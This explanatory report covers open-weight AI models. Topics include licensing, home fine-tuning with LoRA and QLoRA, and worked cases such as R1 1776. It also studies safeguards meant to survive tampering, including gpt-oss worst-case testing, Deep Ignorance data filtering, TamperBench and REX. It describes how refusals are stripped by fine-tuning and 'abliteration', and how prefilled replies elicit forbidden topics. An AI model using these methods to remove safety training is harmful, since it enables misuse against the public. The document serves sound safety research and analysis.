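The supply of open models depends on companies that keep some of their models closed. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an API. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026. It released an open-weight version six months later. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind with every new closed model.

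The largest models also tend to have more license conditions than small ones. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 license but wrote its own license for the 2.4-trillion-weight version. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), a business that sells either access to the model or an AI work assistant needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt.

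Muse Spark Open's threshold is $20 million and applies to companies that offer the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Kimi K3's license also has thresholds for large businesses. For example, products with more than 100 million monthly users must credit the model prominently. DeepSeek's licenses have no revenue limit.

These terms don't restrict hobbyists. They protect the developer from cloud companies that would otherwise sell the same model for less. But most people who use a model this large will do so through such a company, and they could face higher prices if the terms leave fewer hosts.

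### Running a model is easier than modifying it

Strata works because a single token needs only a few experts. Training loses that advantage because it processes many tokens at once. Suppose each token in a 300-token passage uses 6 of 384 experts, selected evenly and independently. The chance that a particular expert goes unused is (1 − 6/384)³⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, so training on one passage would use nearly every expert. A gaming PC would have to read most of the model from its SSD, then read it again to calculate the adjustments.

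Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, is harder still. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, to store the weight, the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. For Kimi K3 that takes about 45 TB, the memory of 156 B300s. Training an adapter takes far less. The eight-chip server that runs K3 has about 0.7 TB to spare, which may be enough for a small adapter. Thunder Compute notes that the license permits fine-tuning, so a small company could rent a server and try it. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* says that such models can also demand considerable technical expertise.

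Most home users can skip that work by downloading a version that someone else has changed, so their PC only has to run it. The name of the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next copy that 新 ran on an RTX 4090 included "abliterated", a hobbyist term for a model whose weights someone has edited to remove its refusals.

Distillation can also transfer a large model's abilities to smaller ones. Meta's license allows developers to train other models on Muse Spark Open's answers, according to Financial Express. A team could rent a server long enough to collect those answers, then use them to train a model that fits on one card.

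## Fine-tuning at home: QLoRA and what followed

The owner of a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can fine-tune a model with 27 billion weights, such as Qwen3.8-27B. Training all of its weights in the usual way takes about 432 GB, the memory of fourteen RTX 5090s. Most of the difference comes from LoRA (2021), which trains only a small adapter, and QLoRA (2023), which also compresses the original weights during training. These methods have made it cheap to change how a model behaves. Giving it new abilities usually costs much more, although the distinction is less clear in some experiments.

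### Where the memory goes

Training repeats the same cycle many times. The software runs example text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted it. It then works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, a program called an optimizer adjusts the weights. A very common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight: m for recent gradients and v for their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, its rule is

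new weight = old weight − learning rate × m ÷ √v

The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and dividing by √v keeps a weight with large or erratic gradients from changing too much at once. All these numbers have to stay in memory, and a common setup uses 16 bytes per weight.

| What the software stores | Bytes per weight | For 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 | 54 GB |
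| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 | 54 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 | 108 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 108 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 108 GB |
| Total | 16 | 432 GB |

Training keeps the 32-bit copy because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Some setups store less. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per weight. Each layer's intermediate results also take up memory, and longer examples need more.

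*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.8-27B* gives a recipe for full fine-tuning on eight GPUs. Fourteen RTX 5090s would cost about $91,000 at November 2026 prices.

### LoRA: training a small add-on

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large tables of weights. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

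W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. The sizes of B and A depend on the rank, a number the user chooses. According to the dimensions NVIDIA lists, a typical large matrix in Qwen3.8-27B turns 5,120 numbers into 17,408, so it holds about 89 million weights. At rank 16, A reduces the 5,120 numbers to 16, and B expands the 16 to 17,408. Together A and B hold 16 × (5,120 + 17,408), or about 360,000, trained numbers, which is 0.4 percent as many as the original matrix holds.

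Every change to the matrix has to pass through those 16 numbers, so a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Because B starts as all zeros, the model's behavior doesn't change until training begins.

Models of this type usually have three such matrices in each layer. A rank-16 adapter for all of them in a 64-layer model has about 69 million trained parameters. At 16 bytes each, these take 1.1 GB of memory during training, and the finished adapter is a file of about 140 MB.

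LoRA also saves computation. For each matrix, full fine-tuning needs three multiplications of about the same size: one to run the model, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to calculate the matrix's own gradients. LoRA replaces the last with a much smaller one. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

The frozen weights still have to be in memory, because the software runs the examples and the error through them. At 16 bits, they are too big for any gaming card.

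### QLoRA: compressing the frozen weights

People already used quantization to run models in 2023, but according to Dettmers and colleagues the existing methods broke down during training. Their solution was to store the frozen weights at 4 bits and train the adapter at 16. Whenever the software needs a frozen matrix, it converts a temporary copy back to 16 bits. The stored 4-bit weights never change, so training never has to make a tiny adjustment to a coarsely rounded number. Three techniques reduced the memory further:

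- NormalFloat is a 4-bit number format designed for model weights. Four bits can represent 16 values. Most weights lie close to zero, in a bell curve, so the format places its values close together near zero and further apart at the extremes. Each value then stands for roughly the same number of weights.
- Double quantization compresses the scaling factors stored with the weights. Each block of 64 weights has its own factor, which at 32 bits adds half a bit per weight. Compressing the factors as well cuts this to about an eighth of a bit, which saves 3 GB on a 65-billion-weight model.
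- Paged optimizers move Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory when a long example briefly fills the graphics card, and bring them back when the optimizer needs them.

QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. The 33-billion-parameter version fit on a 24 GB gaming GPU. The model itself took up nearly all the remaining memory. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the compressed weights took 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB.

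The compression reduced quality little, if at all. QLoRA models averaged 53.1 percent on the academic test MMLU across four sizes of LLaMA and two sets of training examples, compared with 53.0 percent for models trained with 16-bit LoRA. The adapter trains on top of the rounded weights, so it can learn to correct some of the rounding errors. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on small models, and did not establish whether it would match full fine-tuning at 33 or 65 billion weights.

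### Guanaco and its 80 questions

The same team used QLoRA to turn LLaMA into a family of chatbots called Guanaco, training on about 9,000 examples from a crowdsourced collection of conversations. The 33-billion-weight version took less than 12 hours to train on one gaming card, and the 65-billion-weight version took 24 hours on one professional card. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, the larger model earned 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score and the smaller one 97.8 percent.

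This is weak evidence that Guanaco was as good as ChatGPT. The margin of error was 4.4 points. GPT-4 also favored whichever answer it read first, giving the largest Guanaco 101.9 percent of ChatGPT's score when Guanaco's answer came first and 96.7 percent when it came second. It rated its own answers much higher than people did, and its judgments on individual questions agreed only weakly with human judgments. Human judges put the smallest Guanaco third out of eight systems, while GPT-4 put it last. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead of the largest Guanaco.

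Guanaco's knowledge had not improved. The 65-billion-weight LLaMA scored 63.4 percent on MMLU before the training and 62.2 percent after, still well short of GPT-3.5. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot tests of the time were not trustworthy.

### What a 27-billion-weight model needs in 2026

According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide*, QLoRA works on Qwen3.8-27B with 24 GB of memory, while LoRA needs more than 36 GB. The LoRA figure must assume some compression, since the 16-bit weights alone take 54 GB. The guide lists full fine-tuning as needing "4x more VRAM", which is well below 432 GB and would require storing gradients and running averages with fewer bits.

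Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, calls a 24 GB card the minimum for QLoRA on this model, workable for experiments with short examples but tight for real training runs. It describes 48 GB as comfortable. Smaller models need far less memory. In 2023 Dettmers and colleagues estimated that an iPhone could fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 3 million tokens of text a night while charging.

### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

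Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned just as well, as long as the adapters covered all the layers. Many earlier users had attached adapters only to the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and this worked less well even with as many trained parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate would have made LoRA look worse than it is.

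An adapter trained on too many examples runs out of capacity and learns more slowly than the full model would. Networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and a token of ordinary text carries about 1 bit of information that the model could not have predicted. By this rough estimate, the rank-16 adapter described above could memorize about 140 million tokens, or more than 500 long novels. That is ample for a few thousand conversations, but far less than the trillion tokens on which Meta trained even the smallest LLaMA. The estimate probably understates how much data an adapter can handle, because learning a general pattern takes less capacity than memorizing every example.

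Baseten (2025), another cloud vendor, found a similar limit when training models to write up medical consultations. With 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 did worse. Both companies have a commercial interest in cheap fine-tuning, but each also reported where the method fails.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally well on the task they were trained for. Those models may therefore behave differently on other tasks.

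### Reinforcement learning on one card

Reinforcement learning can work with an even smaller adapter because each attempt at a problem provides so little information. Training favors attempts that score above average. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but it receives a single score, which carries about 1 bit. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. Even a rank-1 adapter, which has about 3 million trained numbers for the 8-billion-weight model used, did as well as full fine-tuning.

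Unsloth puts the memory needed for reinforcement learning on Qwen3.8-27B at 24 GB, the same as for QLoRA. Time is the greater obstacle. If each of 320,000 attempts took 2,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 would need about 92 days to generate all 640 million tokens at the 80.6 tokens a second that one user measured. Generating many attempts at once would be much faster, but each attempt in progress needs memory for its own cache.

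### Four modified models

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made s1-32B by training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length before answering (*s1*). They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that Alibaba's models could already answer, and picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favoring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes, or about seven GPU-hours, on 16 H100s, NVIDIA data-center chips with 80 GB of memory each.

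On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 without further training when the software added the word "Wait" as the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Selecting the training examples took more work than training on them, but it mattered a great deal, since a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples got only 11 problems right. Training on all 59,029 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave about the same result as the selected 1,000.

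DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or answered them with official positions. In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity retrained it to make R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. Perplexity did not disclose where it got the answers it used for training.

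eWeek describes a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, whereas the new version analyzed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model still did as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

Few individuals could have done this at home. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 1.34 TB at 16 bits, and full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight would need almost 11 TB of memory. But anyone can download the result, and it was downloaded 57,030 times in one month.

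Compressing R1 1776 can bring back some of the censorship that fine-tuning removed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version. Their program wrote the start of the model's reply to make it list forbidden topics, then checked whether it would help with requests about each one. The uncompressed model remained mostly uncensored, but a copy stored at 8 bits per weight again refused requests on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Home users mostly run compressed copies, so they may encounter some of these refusals.

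A hobbyist who publishes as Jackrong made the programming model Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder from a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B, using hardware from Kyle Hessling, an engineer. Its documentation lists about 24,000 training examples derived from Claude and two open Chinese models. Jackrong trained it with LoRA and Unsloth's software, starting with short examples and moving on to longer ones.

The compressed model solved 335 of 500 real software problems, or 67.0 percent, with reasoning turned off. It ran at about 100 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. The original Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 percent on the same test, but with reasoning turned on, so the comparison does not show whether the extra training helped or hurt. According to the documentation, the compressed model may have become worse at other kinds of work.

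The company Prime Intellect wanted to find out whether strangers could pool their GPUs to improve a model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, another open model from Alibaba. Contributors' machines attempted mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster that the company trusted used the graded attempts to adjust the model's weights. The contributors' machines did about four-fifths of the computation.

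Anyone could join, so the company had to guard against cheating. The software assigned each machine its problems so nobody could pick easy ones. It also recorded traces of the model's internal calculations, which the company's own machines could check much faster than a contributor could produce the answers. This check could detect contributors who used a compressed model to save work.

Those conditions exclude most home users. Jaghouar and colleagues write that contributors can use consumer GPUs, but the uncompressed model takes 62 GB, nearly all the memory of two RTX 5090s. Every contributor had to download all 62 GB for each update, which took 14 minutes on average. The same download would take about 83 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, and the software usually rejected attempts generated with outdated weights.

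Scores on the training problems rose, and Jaghouar and colleagues report an improvement over QwQ-32B. The project also aimed to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a requested length, but the runs were too short for it to learn this. For now, the project is stronger evidence that scattered data-center machines can work together than that gaming PCs can.

| Model | Who changed it | Intended change | Examples or tasks | Training hardware |
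|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 33B | university researchers | conversation | about 9,000 | one 24 GB gaming card, under 12 hours |
| s1-32B | university researchers | long reasoning | 1,000 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | answers on censored topics | 40,000 prompts | not given in its documentation |
| Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder | a hobbyist and an engineer | programming with tools | about 24,000 | the engineer's own, type not given |
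| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect and contributors | mathematics, programming and length control | 285,000 | a central cluster and contributors' GPUs, two weeks |

### Changing behavior and adding capability

A model's capabilities are what it can do under the best conditions anyone can arrange, while its behavior is what it does when someone simply asks. The fine-tuning that produced R1 1776 clearly changed R1's behavior, because R1 already contained much of the information it refused to discuss. When Rager and colleagues began R1's reasoning with the words "I know that", it went on to describe the Tiananmen protests. Refusing dangerous requests is also behavior, which is why home fine-tuning can remove it.

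If fine-tuning with little compute mainly changes a model's behavior, it should help least when the model already applies its knowledge. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on FLAN v2, a collection of tasks similar to the questions in MMLU, and the gains on MMLU shrank steadily as model size increased.

| LLaMA model | MMLU before | MMLU after FLAN v2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1 | 44.5 | 9.4 |
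| 13B | 46.9 | 51.4 | 4.5 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 1.4 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 0.5 |

The small models probably learned how to handle such questions more than they learned new facts. The same training produced a poor chatbot. The 65-billion-weight version earned only 48.4 percent of ChatGPT's score on the 80 questions, compared with Guanaco's 99.3 percent.

s1-32B is harder to classify. Its score on competition mathematics doubled, which looks like a new capability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-32B had seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training and that their examples merely activated the ability. One fact in their favor is that only 53.6 percent of the example solutions were correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from the right answers. But when they let the original model attempt each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, it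 still did worse than s1-32B. Voting fails when the right answer is rare, so this doesn't prove that the original model never found it. To a user who needs the right answer, though, the ability was new.

Reinforcement learning depends even more directly on what a model can already do. If every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing. In a preparatory experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that scores barely rose until they trained it only on problems it solved in one to four of every eight attempts. A long training run can still build on its own gains, since problems that were once too hard become useful as the model improves.

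Larger gains require more computing. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 800,000 examples, and the model scored 72.6 percent on the competition problems, compared with s1-32B's 56.7. Training on that many examples at s1's rate would take about 5,300 GPU-hours. Part of the improvement may come from a better teacher. DeepSeek's examples came from R1, which scored 79.8, while the Gemini model that taught s1-32B scored 60.0. In both cases, the teacher's developer had already paid to develop most of the ability.

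Home fine-tuning therefore works best for bringing out abilities a model already has and for copying habits from a stronger one. Adding a lot of new knowledge is closer to the original training, where adapters do worse than full fine-tuning and every additional token adds to the cost. A small set of specialized facts falls in between, and the owner can often include them in the prompt instead.

### Renting the hardware

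Few people own a 24 GB card, but those who don't can still modify a model in the cloud. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of the seven GPU-hours of training for s1-32B at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices. An RTX 5090 costs more than a hundred times as much. Unsloth provides ready-made programs for fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B for free on Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

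Renters don't have to manage the machines either. In October 2025 Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that trains LoRA adapters on the company's own hardware, according to Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Someone can also rent a server for an afternoon to train an adapter, then download it and use it on a much cheaper computer at home. Both options would remain available if gaming cards were scarce or their sale were limited.

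Renting computing power, unlike fine-tuning at home, involves a company that can ask for identification, keep records or refuse a customer. A service like Tinker receives the training examples and could check them. A company that only rents out the machine sees much less, and to it a seven-hour job to make a model refuse less often looks much like one to make it better at mathematics.

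## Safeguards meant to survive modification: gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals it was trained to give and keep its knowledge. In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety group Alice, stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

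In August 2025 two groups published different responses to this problem. OpenAI assumed that the refusals in its open-weight gpt-oss models would fail, and measured how dangerous the larger model could become without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so that the model would have little such knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

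### OpenAI's worst-case test

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and fits on one data-center chip with 80 GB of memory. Developers of open models usually report how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one.

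OpenAI therefore took the attacker's role before releasing gpt-oss. It assumed the attacker was a skilled group that had specialist data, good software and a budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The company trained two versions of gpt-oss, one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. These versions almost never refused an unsafe request, and OpenAI did not release them.

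Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, its leading closed reasoning model at the time, to be below that level, so it compared gpt-oss with o3. It also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
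|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | lower | clearly higher |
| Professional-level hacking contests | three points lower | not tested |

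The biology version answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly improved the hacking version. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field.

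Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the study and unpublished details, and had an hour to question its authors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a laboratory test that no model could have seen in training and replaced an outdated virology test.

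SecureBio also tested the altered model, which on average scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The review was substantive, but OpenAI still chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more capability out of the model than they did. They had limited training data and basic tools, and most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The study therefore gives a serious estimate of the worst case rather than an upper limit.

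### Marginal risk

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The model was below the High level, and it would not add much to what people could already do with other open models. The second reason concerns marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible given what is already available. If an attacker could do the same thing with Kimi K2, withholding gpt-oss would prevent little harm.

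A model's marginal risk depends on what other models are available, so it can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. While the tests were still under way, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology, so publishing gpt-oss looked safer than it had before.

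OpenAI gave gpt-oss the extra training but tested the Chinese models without it, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese models. Giving them the same training would have made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller.

A series of releases can still add up to a large risk when each one adds little. Suppose every new open model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

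The absolute limit was already close in August 2025. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Given their usual lag behind closed models, open models could be expected to reach that level within about a year. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (October 2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, reported that the open-weight models her team had tested were "quite comparable" to frontier models. A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today would measure its model against much stronger rivals, and could justify releasing one far more capable than gpt-oss.

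Comparing open models only with one another also leaves out the value of delay. AISI argues that open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An open model that shortens the lag by two months gives defenders two months less to prepare, even if another developer would eventually have released an equally capable one.

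### Early attempts to lock the weights

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make trained-in safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best known, TAR, in which the developer simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks achieve less. The paper presented TAR as the first method to hold up under the tests it considered, and concluded that progress was "tractable".

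O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR in their experiments because later tests by two other teams had found that it resisted further training poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings of each. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, one with TAR. The team counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a broken model is of little use. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Under the worst attack, every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74.

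Developers tend to report better results for their own defenses than outside testers find. The length of an attack is usually measured in steps, each one a round of adjustments to the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in outside tests the best defenses last only several hundred.

One reason for the difference is that an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A defense that stops 95 percent of independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of failing at least once in 40 attempts. A developer who tested only a few attacks could easily miss one that works.

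### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

These defenses are meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. As home fine-tuning shows, bringing out an existing ability takes much less training than teaching a new one. If the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to teach it.

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how the team filtered that text.

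A simple program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged those that needed a closer check. A small language model then classified the flagged documents, so that an ordinary medical article would not be removed just for mentioning pathogens. This two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text.

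The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores outside biology did not drop.

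The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text made no difference to them, but the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

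O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost about $140 at the hourly price Stanford's Alpaca team paid in 2023. An attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford 100,000. The text may be harder to get. The research collection used in these attempts contains 24,453 documents, and it and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble, but a group that did so could reuse it on the next model. Nobody yet knows how much of it a real attack would need.

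OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less effect. It removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, presumably because a model can still learn a fact that appears half as often.

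### Facts in the prompt, and habits

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tests this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

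O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds less danger than it might seem to, since a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model could also explain the document to a novice or combine it with others. The small models in the study were too weak to show how much that would help.

Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of bad behavior. When other researchers removed insults and other toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on habits. Technical facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests needs no special information and can emerge from almost any text.

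The team also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping this would work better than leaving the material out. It gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, even though it was wrong.

### Newer methods in 2026

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that a filter that removes whole documents lets dangerous text through if it is too lenient and discards material the model needs for other work if it is too strict. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this problem by removing individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

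The largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is promising for larger models. Restoring the largest filtered model to normal took 13 times as much medical text as restoring a model that had "unlearned" medicine through later training.

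Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to know when to refuse. After the same refusal training, a model trained on data with the medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data. But gpt-oss-120b has about 65 times as many weights as their largest model, and they could not afford to train one large enough to have dangerous abilities.

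Filtering has to happen before training, while unlearning can be applied to a finished model but may not survive ordinary use. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, as most people do to run one at home. A user could therefore restore the hidden knowledge accidentally, much as compression brought back some of the censorship that Perplexity had trained out of R1.

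*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the model to store hazardous knowledge in them. The developer then deletes those experts from the public version and can keep a complete version for approved researchers. A light round of unlearning removes hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model.

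The researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tried REX on three current open models. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on WMDP-Bio, where a lower score is safer and random guessing scores 25 percent. The last column shows how much of the lost score returned after further training on 250 million tokens of general text with the life-science material removed.

| Version | Before further training | After | Share regained |
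|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | |
| Unlearning only | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| REX, trained further after the experts were gone | 32.4% | 63.0% | 60% |
| REX, trained further before the final deletion | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where a developer finishes training the full model and then deletes the experts. The row above it is closer to what happens when someone downloads the public version and fine-tunes it. After fine-tuning, that version scored almost exactly the 62.9 percent that the model had scored when the experts were deleted without any unlearning. One of the other two models shows the same pattern. This suggests that fine-tuning reversed the unlearning but not the deletion. Deliberately retraining the model on biology would presumably recover more, but the team did not test that.

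REX also reduced some of the model's legitimate ability. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent before further training, with most of the loss in biology and health.

On October 26, 2026, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported on specialized models that work with proteins, which are smaller than language models and easier to retrain. Filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason to publish their weights. Filtering that worked for a 6.9-billion-weight language model may not work for other models.

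### Whom a higher cost stops

The best of these methods make it harder to give a model certain knowledge. That should stop a curious user and may stop a small group without a biologist. It would do little against a government laboratory, which already employs people with the knowledge and could assemble the training text. The protection also lasts only until someone adds the knowledge and publishes the altered model.

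Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. REX lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge with little effect on general ability, but that test does not measure whether a model can break into a network. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, the main obstacle was the model's weakness at long tasks of any kind. Developers are working hard to fix that weakness because it also makes models less useful for legitimate work.

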